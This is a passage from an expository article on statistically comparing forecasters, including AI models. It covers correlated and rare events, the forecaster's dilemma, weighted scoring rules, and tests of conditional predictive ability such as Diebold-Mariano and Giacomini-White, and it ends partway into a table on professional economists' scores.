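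Outcomes can be correlated without the loss differentials being correlated. If a crisis surprises A and B equally, it worsens both scores and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that treating forecast scores as independent is a much weaker assumption than treating the weather as independent, because a good forecast already accounts for much of what neighbouring places and days have in common. So τ is largest for forecasters who would react differently to the same shock.

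*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) extends the lottery-like contest described earlier to questions that share causes. Each question may depend strongly on a block of up to b questions, but only slightly on all the others combined. In the worst case, the number of questions needed to guarantee a good winner grows with b², so blocks of ten require 100 times as many. If the questions fall into separate blocks of ten, and those within each block always resolve the same way, ten times as many are enough because each block acts as one question.

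In their example of local elections, each state forms a block. The guarantee allows for a surprise in one state, but very little for a national one. It ensures a winner within 0.02 of the best expected score only if results outside a question's block shift that question's probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A national swing towards one party would usually shift it by much more.

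### Fifteen questions about rare events

Rare events can put forecasters in the wrong order even when the questions are independent. Suppose a tournament has fifteen independent questions, each about an event with a 2% chance. One forecaster always says 0%, another always says the correct 2%, and a third always says 10%.

| Events that happen | Chance | Brier score of 0% | Brier score of 2% | Brier score of 10% |
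|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0100 |
| One | 22.6% | 0.0667 | 0.0644 | 0.0633 |
| Two | 3.2% | 0.1333 | 0.1284 | 0.1167 |
| Long-run average | | 0.0200 | 0.0196 | 0.0260 |

In 74% of windows, no event happens and the 0% forecaster ranks first. If one event happens, the order reverses and the 10% forecaster ranks first. When each forecaster repeats a single number, the best Brier score goes to whoever is closest to the share of questions on which the event happened. With fifteen questions, that share can only be 0%, 6.7%, 13.3% and so on, so the perfect forecaster, who says 2%, is never the closest of the three. The 2% forecaster needs about 600 independent questions to beat the 0% forecaster 95% of the time.

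The long-run averages also show that the Brier score penalises a forecast of 0% only slightly. That forecast scores 0.0004 worse than the true probability, while a forecast of 10% scores 0.0064 worse. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that, for any event with less than a 50% chance, a forecast of 0% has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true probability. *The problem with the Brier score* objects that if the true chance is 10%, the score favours 0% over 25%, although most people would rather have the warning that the 25% forecast gives.

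Under the log score, a single event puts the 0% forecaster last, but short records are still a problem. In the fifteen-question example, the 0% forecaster still wins if no events occur, and the 10% forecaster still wins if one does.

Large samples can also contain little information about rare events. Earthquake scientists divide a region into small cells and forecast the chance of an earthquake in each. Serafini and colleagues compare two forecasts for 10,000 cells, one with a 0.1% chance per cell and the other with a third of that. They declare a preference only if a confidence interval for the difference in Brier scores excludes zero, which happens only if there are more than 12 earthquakes or fewer than two. If 0.1% is exactly right, ten earthquakes are expected and the chance of more than 12 is about 21%, so the test would usually end without a preference, despite the threefold difference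 between the forecasts.

When a tournament mixes rare events with events that are about as likely as not, the rare ones hardly affect the ranking. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% chance and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the 50% questions gets an average penalty of about 0.125. Someone who has no insight into the rare events but cuts the penalty on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and ranks higher.

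### Fifteen questions with one cause

The fifteen questions could instead all depend on one cause. Suppose they ask whether fifteen banks will fail, and there is a 2% chance of a financial crisis in which all of them fail, but without a crisis none does. Each bank still has a 2% chance of failing and the long-run averages don't change, but the design effect is now 15, so the fifteen questions provide only as much information as one.

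The 0% forecaster now ranks first in 98% of windows instead of 74%. If the tournament runs one window a year for ten years, the chance that no bank fails is 82%. With 150 independent questions, the chance would be 5%. An organiser who counted the questions would see 150 correct forecasts of 0% and might conclude that the risk was negligible, but the record contains only ten independent observations of an event expected once in 50 years.

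If the crisis comes, the 0% forecaster scores 1 for that year, the 2% forecaster 0.96 and the 10% forecaster 0.81. Who leads overall then depends on the length of the record. With one crisis in the record, the 10% forecaster leads if it covers 16 years or fewer, and the 2% forecaster leads if it covers 17 to 99 years. Beyond 100 years, the 0% forecaster leads again, because one crisis is fewer than expected over so long a period.

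### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened, as people may be inclined to do after one, rewards exaggeration. If we scored only those of the fifteen questions where the event happened, the 10% forecaster would always beat the 2% forecaster, and someone who said 100% every time would get a perfect score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave its name to this problem, in which forecasters must choose between honest forecasts and exaggerated ones that will look better if a disaster happens.

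The demonstration uses 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and random noise, with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the overall distribution, which is centred on zero. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast, which is more than two standard deviations of the outcome.

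They scored each forecaster's single best guess by its squared error and the full probability distribution by the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). The CRPS treats the distribution as a yes-or-no forecast at every possible threshold ("will the outcome be above this value?") and adds up the Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, highest 5% only | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% only |
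|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all outcomes but the best on the highest 5%. It does well there because extreme outcomes in this simulation are mostly noise. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecast is on average 1.33 too low. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is only 1.17 too high. If most of the variation were predictable, the perfect forecaster would score best on the extremes too. So the dilemma is worst in fields where prediction is hard, and Lerch and colleagues name economics and earthquakes as likely cases.

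Using a proper score doesn't fix the problem of scoring only disasters, because a proper score rewards honest probabilities only when it is applied to every case. Lerch and colleagues show that if a score counts some outcomes more than others, a forecaster's best strategy is to scale each outcome's probability by its weight. Scoring only disasters is the extreme case, because every other outcome has a weight of zero.

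Less obvious weights have the same effect. Sempere and Lawsen found one in the scoring of Good Judgment Open, which averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the life of each question. Suppose a question can run for up to a year, and the event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks in and no chance after that. Those two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, because the question then closes, but only 2/52 of it if the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by opening at 74%.

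Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses supermarket sales to show how easily evaluators make this mistake. If they look only at products that sold nothing on a given day, every forecast will turn out too high, because none can be negative. This happens even if the forecasts were unbiased. Tichy recommends grouping products by their forecasts instead, for example by checking whether those with expected sales of about five sold five on average. More generally, evaluators can safely select cases by anything known when the forecast was made, such as how volatile markets were at the time.

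The dilemma also appears in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared economic models on American growth from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model with changing volatility had a better CRPS a year ahead than one with constant volatility, 0.329 against 0.359. It looked worse when scored only on the weakest tenth of quarters, 0.970 against 0.870. When they selected for high inflation in the same way, all four models they tested seemed to predict it better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is absurd. They also cite work by Denrell and Fang, in which economists who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

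### Scores that emphasise extremes

An organiser may still care more about floods than about drizzle. *Weighted scoring rules* can reflect this and remain proper because they weight thresholds rather than outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS, for example, adds up the Brier scores only for high thresholds, such as "will more than 100 millimetres of rain fall?", but does so every day, wet or dry, so a false alarm on a dry day worsens the score. In the simulation, this score ranks the forecasters correctly again, with 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses the same approach to compare an AI weather model with a conventional one on heavy rain.

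The choice of score can decide whether AI or conventional models seem better at forecasting extremes. Biegert and colleagues compared three AI weather models with the main physics-based model of ECMWF, the European weather centre, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model was generally best when they scored only the records that occurred. When they used a threshold-weighted squared error instead, it was considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

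The physics-based model predicted records much more often than the AI models did. For heat, it missed 47% of the records that occurred, and 65% of the records it predicted did not happen. Aurora, the best AI model on most measures, missed 73%, but only 29% of the records it predicted did not happen. Scoring only the records that occurred leaves out false alarms. The weighted squared error counts them, but penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, which would be an odd weighting for someone deciding whether to evacuate a town.

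*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) proposes correcting each model's systematic errors before applying the weighted score. The resulting score measures how much information the forecasts contain, and the physics-based model and the better AI models scored much closer together on it. But it doesn't show how misleading the original forecasts were.

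Weighted scores don't make up for the shortage of data either. Lerch and colleagues simulated tests comparing a correct forecast with one whose tails were wrong, with only about five outcomes expected in the extreme region. Tests using the ordinary log score detected the difference much more often than tests using weighted scores. A theorem by the statisticians Neyman and Pearson explains why. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to all the data, and a test using the log score is nearly equivalent.

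If no outcome in the sample reaches the threshold, the weighted CRPS favours whichever forecast gave extremes the lower probability, just as a 0% forecast scores best when a rare event doesn't happen. Lerch and colleagues simulated 100 outcomes from a distribution prone to extremes and compared a forecast that partly allowed for extremes with one that did not. As they raised the threshold, their tests stopped favouring the better forecast and increasingly favoured the worse one.

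Even with unlimited data, scores cannot reliably show whether a forecast treats the most extreme events correctly. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) proves that no proper scoring rule, weighted or not, can be used to reliably tell whether a forecast has the right kind of tail. Replacing the far end of a forecast distribution with one that makes enormous events far more likely can change the expected score by an arbitrarily small amount. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens this result and suggests checking calibration in the tail directly, though this check also requires some extreme events to have occurred.

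### Betting every answer on one guess

A shared cause can distort a ranking even if it isn't rare. In Paleka and colleagues' earlier example, a forecaster could gamble by answering every question about American politics in 2025 as if one result of the 2024 presidential election were certain. The forecaster could choose the more likely winner, or the one whose presidency would be easier to predict.

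They work out the consequences in a simple game. A hidden fair coin decides whether a second coin will land heads two thirds or one third of the time, and the contestants forecast the probability of heads for a long series of flips of the second coin. One gambler always says 2/3 and another always says 1/3. The honest forecaster says 1/2, the best attainable forecast before the flips begin. Under the log score, the gambler who guessed right has an expected penalty of 0.64 per flip, the honest forecaster 0.69 and the other gambler 0.87.

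The honest forecaster does better on average, since a gambler's long-run penalty is 0.75, but in a long series one of the two gamblers almost always wins. Extra flips make the honest forecaster more certain to lose, whereas a long enough contest with independent questions would favour honest forecasts.

The 2022 contest winner mentioned earlier thought about the contest in this way, dividing each possible answer's chance of being accurate by the number of competitors with similar answers. An AI system could get the same advantage without any strategy. If many models enter a benchmark and each leans towards a different view of the election, the top score will probably go to a model whose view happened to be right. It is unclear how often this happens, because language models are not very consistent from one question to the next and may not apply a single assumption to all their answers.

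This is why Paleka and colleagues advise testing on several periods, each with its own forecast date. Changing only the resolution dates is not enough, because forecasts made in September 2024 about the following spring and autumn all depend on the same election. In the variance formula, they count more like one window than two.

In the coin game, a gambler who makes a fresh guess each period must be right in more than three quarters of the periods to beat the honest forecaster. The chance of doing so is 50% with one period, about 6% with four, and 0.6% with twenty. Four periods may still be too few for a leaderboard with many entrants. If 20 gamblers guess independently, there is a 72% chance that at least one is right all four times.

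Paleka and colleagues also point out that investors look at how much a fund's returns vary, as well as at their average. The equivalent for forecasters is to publish scores for each period. In the coin game, the honest forecaster scores 0.69 every time, while most gamblers switch between 0.64 and 0.87. A gambler who has guessed right every time will look as steady as the honest forecaster until the first wrong guess.

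## Tests of conditional predictive ability

One forecaster may score better in calm periods and another in a crisis. This pattern is useful only if it is more than luck and people can tell which kind of period they are in when they choose a forecaster. Economists have developed statistical tests for such patterns, mostly to compare forecasts of inflation, growth and share prices. The tests require only two sets of scores on the same events, so they apply equally to people and AI systems.

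### The standard test of average accuracy

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. It starts from the loss differential in each period, d, which is A's score minus B's. The test statistic divides the average of d over n periods, d̄, by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V/n).

If the periods are independent, V is the ordinary variance of d, and the test is the paired comparison described earlier for independent questions. If d tends to resemble its previous value, V also includes twice the covariances between d and its earlier values, which usually makes the standard error larger. When two forecasters are equally accurate on average, the statistic falls outside ±1.96 by luck about 5% of the time in long records.

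Diebold stresses in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy Twenty Years Later* that the Diebold-Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, not the models behind them. The test therefore suits a tournament, where the organiser may see only probabilities.

*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues, 2020) reviews a field in which 28 deep-learning papers had appeared in five years. Few studies tested whether differences in accuracy were significant. Several used test periods of a week, and one used a single day. Lago and colleagues recommend at least a year.

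A significant result can still depend on the evaluation window. *Forecast Evaluation and Selection in Unstable Environments* (Richter and Smetanina, 2020) compared two models that forecast the daily volatility of IBM's share price, with up to 1,500 days of forecasts starting in December 2010. Richter and Smetanina ran the Diebold-Mariano test from many starting dates. Some dates gave a significant win for one model, some for the other, and many gave no significant difference.

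Relative accuracy also changed around the financial crisis of 2007–09. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) compares the Federal Reserve's forecasts of American growth with those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists. Both were roughly accurate from 2003 to 2007. During the crisis, the survey's forecasts underestimated the downturn by more than the Federal Reserve's did, and afterwards the Federal Reserve's overestimated the recovery by more, so averaging over the whole decade partly cancels these differences.

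### The Giacomini-White test

Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test a stricter kind of equality. Two forecasters have equal *conditional predictive ability* if their expected loss differential is zero at every forecast date, given what was known on that date:

E[d(t+1) | information at time t] = 0.

Two forecasters have equal conditional predictive ability if nobody can predict whose next forecast will score better. They can be equally accurate on average without meeting this condition, for example if A is predictably better in calm periods and B in volatile ones.

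If the null hypothesis (the claim under test) is true, d is uncorrelated with anything known beforehand. The test checks this in five steps:

1. Choose a *test function*, h, which is a short list of q quantities known at the time of the forecasts. One is usually the constant 1, which checks the average. Others might be the previous loss differential or an indicator of recession.
2. Multiply each quantity by the loss differential that followed it. This gives a list of q products, Z, for each period.
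3. Average Z over the n periods to get Z̄. Under the null, every entry should be close to zero.
4. Calculate the matrix Ω, which holds the average square of each product and the average of each pair of products multiplied together.
5. Combine these into a single number, the Wald statistic W = n · Z̄′ Ω⁻¹ Z̄. It adds up the squared averages, each relative to its own noise, and allows for correlations between them.

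In long records, W follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom if the null is true. At the 5% level, an analyst rejects the null if W exceeds 3.84 with one quantity, 5.99 with two or 7.81 with three.

The entries of Ω are *uncentred* second moments, meaning that the analyst squares the products without first subtracting their averages, which are already zero under the null. If the null is false, skipping the subtraction makes Ω larger and W smaller, so the test is slightly less likely to reject the null.

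In the working-paper version, Giacomini and White (2003) warn that the test may have no power if the test function h leaves out the condition that matters. Adding irrelevant quantities to h also weakens the test, because it raises the critical value.

### Forty quarters of forecasts

Suppose A and B have both made forecasts for 40 quarters. A measure of market volatility, available at the start of each quarter, marks 32 quarters as calm and 8 as volatile.

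| | Calm | Volatile | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Average of d | −0.01 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of d | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.037 |
| Sum of d | −0.32 | +0.32 | 0 |
| Sum of d² | 0.0232 | 0.0328 | 0.056 |

The Diebold-Mariano statistic is exactly zero. For the conditional test, let h contain two indicators, one that equals 1 in calm quarters and one that equals 1 in volatile quarters. No quarter is both, so W is the sum of two separate terms, each the squared sum of d divided by the sum of d²:

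W = 0.32²/0.0232 + 0.32²/0.0328 ≈ 4.4 + 3.1 = 7.5.

This is above the critical value of 5.99, and luck alone would produce a value this high about 2% of the time. The analyst can therefore reject the hypothesis that nobody could predict whose forecasts would be better, even though the average gap is zero.

Giacomini and White then suggest a rule for choosing between the two forecasters. The analyst regresses d on h, uses the regression to predict the next loss differential, and picks A if the prediction is below a chosen threshold and B if it is above. With a threshold of zero, this means using A in calm quarters and B in volatile ones. Over the 40 quarters, the rule would have lowered the average loss by 0.008 compared with using either forecaster throughout. This estimate is biased upward because it comes from the same quarters used to fit the rule.

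The evidence for switching to B in volatile quarters is weak. More than half of W comes from the calm quarters. An ordinary t-test on the eight volatile quarters gives a t-statistic of 2.1, below the 2.36 needed for significance at the 5% level, and the 95% confidence interval for A's disadvantage runs from −0.005 to 0.085. If the eight quarters belong to two crises, they may provide little more information than two independent observations.

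Detecting a true gap of 0.04 in volatile quarters with 80% power takes at least 12 such quarters, by the earlier sample-size formula. If one quarter in five is volatile, that requires about 15 years of forecasts, or about 60 years if the true gap is 0.02.

Giacomini and White applied their test to three ways of condensing 146 monthly American data series into forecasts. For four price indexes, they could not distinguish any of the three from a simple forecast based on the index's own past. For four measures of economic activity, a method called Bayesian shrinkage generally performed best. Their test compares whole forecasting methods, including how forecasters estimate a model and how much past data they use. For an AI forecaster, the method would include the prompt, the search tools and the number of runs as well as the language model.

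*Realized Stochastic Volatility Models with Skew-t Distributions for Volatility and Tail Risk* (Takahashi, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adding data on price movements within each day improves forecasts of share-price volatility. Over the main sample, these data improved forecasts for both the Dow Jones and Japan's Nikkei 225, although the evidence for the Dow Jones depended on the measure of volatility. During the COVID-19 period, the improvement persisted for the Nikkei but disappeared for the Dow Jones. The comparison splits the record by date, so it shows that the advantage changed but not whether anyone could have predicted the change.

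### Why the condition must be known beforehand

An analyst who sorts quarters by how turbulent they turned out to be can find the same pattern even when two forecasters are equally good. In the earlier example of a yearly tournament about coups, defaults and crashes, the best attainable forecast is 16%, because nobody can tell in advance whether a year will be ordinary (10% of questions resolve yes) or bad (40%). Suppose A always says 12% and B always says 20%. Both are 4 points from the best attainable forecast, so their expected scores are equal at every forecast date, and the null hypothesis is true.

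When years are grouped by outcome, the expected loss differential is −0.0096 in ordinary years and +0.0384 in bad ones, almost exactly the gaps in the 40-quarter example. An analyst who used the outcome as the condition could reject the null and conclude that B is the forecaster to use in bad years. But this is the forecaster's dilemma applied to whole periods, and nobody could act on the conclusion because bad years can only be identified afterwards.

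Market volatility in the previous month and the interest rate on the forecast date are valid conditions because both are known when the forecast is made. Analysts often use official recession dates, but these are invalid because they are announced later. The committee that dates American recessions announced only in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. Revised economic statistics cause the same problem if they differ from the figures first published.

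The analyst also has to choose the condition before looking at the scores, because trying several conditions raises the risk of a false positive, just as testing many entrants does.

### Objections to the null hypothesis

The null hypothesis may be too strict ever to hold. If A forecasts a, B forecasts b, and the best attainable probability is p, the expected gap between their Brier scores is, as before,

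(a − b)(a + b − 2p).

When the forecasts differ, this is zero only if p lies exactly halfway between them. Equal conditional predictive ability therefore requires the best attainable probability to be the midpoint of the two forecasts on every question where they differ. The forecasts of 12% and 20% meet this requirement only because the example was built that way.

Giacomini and White knew this and used it to generate data for their simulations. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (Zhu and Timmermann, 2020) raises it as an objection. Economists often re-estimate a model on a *rolling window*, such as the latest ten years of data, so each forecast contains errors that depend on which years are in the window. The midpoint could always be right only if the economy followed those errors. The first version of the paper concludes that the null "cannot be valid" under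 rolling estimation.

In a later revision, Zhu and Timmermann say instead that the null fails "generally, though not always". A referee had suggested counterexamples, including one in which the outcome's expected value is the average of two moving averages and each forecaster uses one of them. The impossibility proof still applies if the outcome depends on data older than the window, as it does in many standard economic models.

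McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructs another case where the null holds, mainly to show how contrived such a case has to be. One forecaster always predicts zero, the other predicts the average of recent observations, and the outcome must be centred on exactly half of that average. McCracken then imagines inflation forecasts from Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan. Under the null, expected inflation is always the midpoint of the two banks' forecasts. If the null also holds for Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, then J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs must always make identical forecasts.

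A null hypothesis can be useful without being exactly true, as McCracken acknowledges, but then the test should be good at detecting departures from it, and in McCracken's simulations it usually was not. With 25 to 175 forecasts, one version generally detected departures well under 25% of the time. Even with 1,000 forecasts, detection rates ranged from about 10% to 80%. For forecasts 12 periods ahead, a version with two quantities also rejected a true null up to 40% of the time in small samples, instead of 5%.

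Giacomini and White's simulations were more encouraging. Their test detected a modest correlation between consecutive loss differentials more than half the time. But they generated the loss differentials directly, whereas McCracken simulated outcomes and forecasts. An earlier note, McCracken (2019), also found that the tests can be accurate and powerful in large enough samples.

A narrower null hypothesis avoids much of the objection. Zhu and Timmermann assume that the test conditions on everything known at the forecast date, but Giacomini and White's definition also allows it to condition on less. If it conditions only on whether a quarter is calm or volatile, the null requires the average gap to be zero within each group, and p need not be the midpoint on every question. Many pairs of forecasters could come close to that. However, successive loss differentials may now be correlated, and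 the simple Ω omits this correlation, so the analyst should add covariances between periods, as in the Diebold-Mariano test.

### When rare shocks mislead the tests

Adding those covariances doesn't always work either. Zhu and Timmermann simulated two forecasters with equal average accuracy, one predicting the average of the last ten observations and the other predicting zero. The outcomes were skewed, with occasional large falls. The table shows how often three tests, run at the 5% level on 100 observations, wrongly found a difference.

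| Skew of the outcomes | Giacomini-White | Diebold-Mariano | t-test on two half-records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Strong | 17% | 16% | 5% |
| Extreme | 42% | 38% | 9% |

The last column is a *subsample t-test*. The analyst divides the record into a few blocks, averages d within each, and runs a t-test on those averages. This suits forecasting tournaments because each block can be a separate evaluation window, which allows the test to account for period luck.

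Two blocks give very little power, however. The statistic has to exceed 12.7, which happens only if the two averages have the same sign and are within about 17% of each other. With ten blocks, the threshold is only 2.26.

A different problem can arise when a forecaster estimates a model once and never updates it. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gives a counterexample in which two methods are equally accurate on average, yet the test statistic grows without limit as the record gets longer. Suppose A always predicts the average of one initial batch of data and B always predicts zero. Their expected losses can be equal when averaged over all the batches A might have received. But A received only one batch, so all its forecasts share the same estimation error. A longer record then shows with increasing certainty which method is better given that batch.

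A language model with fixed weights is in a similar position. With enough questions, a test can show that one trained model beats another, but not that the first developer's training method would again produce the better model if both developers trained new ones.

### When nobody knows which condition matters

The *fluctuation test*, which Giacomini and Rossi published in 2010, doesn't require the analyst to name a condition. It averages d over a moving window of fixed length, divides each average by its standard error, and takes the result furthest from zero. The null is that the two forecasters are equally accurate at all times. Because the test searches over many windows, its critical value is higher than 1.96, and is about 3.2 when each window covers a fifth of the record.

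In the 40-quarter example, suppose the eight volatile quarters are consecutive and the window is eight quarters long. The largest statistic is then about 3.0, just short of significance. If the volatile quarters are instead spread evenly over the decade, every window contains only one or two, and the statistic stays close to zero. The test is best at detecting slow, lasting changes in relative accuracy.

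Giacomini and Rossi also proposed a test for whether one forecaster overtook the other once and stayed ahead. Neither test shows who will be ahead next. Richter and Smetanina use recent loss differentials to estimate the probability that A will beat B in the next period, with a confidence interval. They prefer one model only if the interval excludes 50%.

*Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence* (Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2021) develops a test for comparing two forecasts whose relative accuracy may switch back and forth with a measurable condition, such as economic growth. The analyst specifies the condition but not the level at which relative accuracy changes. In the simplest version, the expected loss differential is μ when the condition is below a threshold γ, and μ + θ when it is above. The null hypothesis is that μ and θ are both zero. Because the test estimates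 γ from the same data, it replaces the ordinary chi-squared critical values with ones that allow for the search over thresholds.

Odendahl and colleagues applied their test to forecasts of how much American shares would outperform safe assets between 1966 and 2011. A model using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates was no better on average than the historical mean, but was significantly better when economic growth was low. The Giacomini-White and fluctuation tests showed no significant difference. In forecasts of industrial production from 1971 to 2019, data on job vacancies and durable goods orders helped when financial conditions were tight.

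Investors could not have used the share-price result directly. The improvement was small, and the monthly growth estimates come from a 2020 paper, so a forecaster in the 1970s did not have them.

### Comparing many forecasters across conditions

Pairwise tests become unwieldy when there are dozens of forecasters. In 2022 Jia Li, Zhipeng Liao and Rogier Quaedvlieg published a test of *conditional superior predictive ability*, which compares one benchmark forecaster with all the others at once. The null is that the benchmark's expected loss is no higher than any competitor's at any value of a chosen conditioning variable, such as volatility. For each competitor, the test estimates how the expected difference in loss from the benchmark varies with that variable. It rejects the null if any competitor is significantly better than the benchmark at any value, using a critical value that accounts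 for the search over competitors and values.

Repeating the test with each forecaster as the benchmark produces a list of forecasters that might be best under all conditions. The list can be misleading when some conditions are rare. In the 40-quarter example, a simplified version of the procedure runs separate one-sided tests at the 2.5% level on the calm and volatile quarters. B is removed from the list because A is significantly better in the 32 calm quarters (t = 2.2, against a critical value of 2.0). A remains because the eight volatile quarters are too few to show that B is better in them (t = 2.1, against 2.4). The test therefore tends to favour forecasters who do well in calm periods when most of the record is calm, even though it is designed to check every condition.

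### Checking the scores as they arrive

The tests described so far assume that the forecasters are compared once, on a record whose length was fixed in advance. Organisers of a live leaderboard may instead test every week and announce a winner as soon as a difference becomes significant. If two forecasters are equally good and the organiser runs a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. With 20 such tests, it is about 25%.

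*Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, by Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas, develops methods that remain valid however often the organiser checks the scores. The methods are based on a betting game in which a sceptic starts with $1 and bets before each question that A will score better than B. If A never has the better expected score, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the sceptic's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The organiser can stop and declare A better as soon as the money reaches $20.

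In the earlier case, the true gap was 0.02 between forecasts 15 percentage points apart on events with a 50% chance. With the best constant bet, the sceptic's money typically reaches $20 after about 340 questions, close to the 350 that a conventional test needs for 80% power. In practice the sceptic has to learn how much to bet, so reaching $20 takes longer.

The null hypothesis in this simple game is that A is not better on any question. Choe and Ramdas also test whether A is better on average, even if B is better on some questions. They construct *confidence sequences*, which are confidence intervals that an organiser can update after every question, with a 95% chance that all of them are correct. These must be wider than ordinary intervals. In one standard version for normally distributed data, tuned to a particular sample size, the interval at that size is about 1.55 times as wide, so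 the same precision requires about 2.4 times as many questions.

Choe and Ramdas tried their methods on baseball and weather forecasts. The methods don't assume that conditions stay the same, but they estimate only the average expected gap between two forecasters' scores on the questions asked so far. If a leaderboard has run only in calm months, its confidence sequence will narrow around the gap for calm periods. The methods remove errors from checking the results repeatedly, but they don't correct for luck in which period the questions cover.

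### Overlapping yes/no questions

The simplest versions of these tests assume one outcome per period, known before the next forecast. A forecasting site may have hundreds of yes/no questions open at once, with different deadlines, so an analyst has to adapt the tests in several ways.

The outcomes of questions opened on the same date share many causes, so the analyst should first average their loss differentials into a single value for that date. A site that opens 100 questions a quarter for ten years then has 40 observations, not 4,000.

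The test must also allow for overlap between dates. If every question lasts a year and a new batch opens each quarter, each batch overlaps the previous three by nine, six and three months. If the loss differentials come from independent quarterly shocks, their correlations with those of the previous three batches are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The long-run variance is then 1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4 times the ordinary variance, so 40 quarterly batches carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. In the earlier example, this would cut W from 7.5 to about 2.

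Giacomini and White's version for longer horizons includes these covariances in Ω. McCracken found so many false rejections at long horizons because there was too little data to estimate them well. When questions differ in length, Ω has to include covariances at lags up to the length of the longest question.

When questions overlap, a test function that includes A's recent performance can use only questions that had resolved by the forecast date. For year-long questions, this usually limits it to forecasts made at least a year earlier. Sequential methods also have to wait for outcomes. One approach is to split the questions into several interleaved series, each without overlaps, and then combine the evidence.

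Early resolution can bring selection bias back. A question such as "will this government fall by December?" resolves yes as soon as the event happens, but resolves no only at the deadline. If an analyst scores a batch of such year-long questions after six months, every question that has resolved will have resolved yes, so the forecaster who gave higher probabilities will look better. The analyst should wait until every deadline in the batch has passed.

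Forecasters may also revise their probabilities daily. Those revisions are not independent observations, so the analyst should compare one forecast per question at a fixed time, or average the daily scores over a period fixed in advance.

For AI forecasters, conditions that vary between questions are much easier to test than conditions that vary between periods. For example, a researcher could use Bosse and colleagues' 1,499 questions about late 2025 to test whether GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 Mini depends on the subject or the time to the deadline, but not whether it depends on market turmoil, because the questions all come from one short period. A model replaced after a year has forecasts from only four quarters, perhaps none of them volatile. An organiser could build a longer record by always entering a developer's newest model. The test would then compare policies for choosing a model, and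 a difference between calm and volatile periods might just reflect which models were in use in each.

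## Whether past accuracy predicts later accuracy

If scores reflect skill, forecasters who do well in one set of years should tend to do well in the next. Outcome luck doesn't repeat, so a lasting lead is good evidence against it. Period luck is harder to rule out, because a forecaster's habits also last. An economist who always expects slightly weaker growth than everyone else will score well in a long slump and badly in a long boom, with no change in skill.

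The longest records come from quarterly surveys of professional economists on growth and inflation. The best-known tournaments on world politics are shorter but include many more questions.

### Reshuffling the economists' scores

Economists have argued for decades about whether some of them forecast better than others. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, recount the early exchanges. In 1987 Herman Stekler ranked 24 forecasters from the Blue Chip survey of 1977 to 1982 and found significant differences in ability. Three years later Roy Batchelor showed that Stekler had used the wrong test statistic, and that with the right one the data were consistent with equal ability.

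D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan later devised a test that works even when people join, leave and skip surveys. It has three steps:

1. Divide each forecaster's squared error by the average squared error of everyone who answered the same survey, so that hard quarters don't count against those who took part in them. A score of 1 is average and lower is better.
2. Average these relative scores for each forecaster.
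3. Within each survey, deal the relative scores out at random to imaginary forecasters who answered the same surveys as the real ones. Repeat this 1,000 times and see how good the best imaginary forecaster usually looks.

They applied it to 309 members of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2009. Most seemed equally good at forecasting, apart from a small group who were very bad at it.

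Clements (2020), in *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better Than Those of Others?*, ran the test on 150 rounds of the same survey, from 1981 to 2018. The survey asks for a single best guess and for the probabilities that growth or inflation will fall in each of several ranges. Clements scored the probabilities with the *ranked probability score*, a version of the CRPS for ranges. The last two columns of the table show how often chance produced a better score, first for the top forecaster and then for the one who beat three quarters of the others.

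| Forecast | Best score | Range of best scores from chance | Chance beats the best | Chance beats the top-quarter forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
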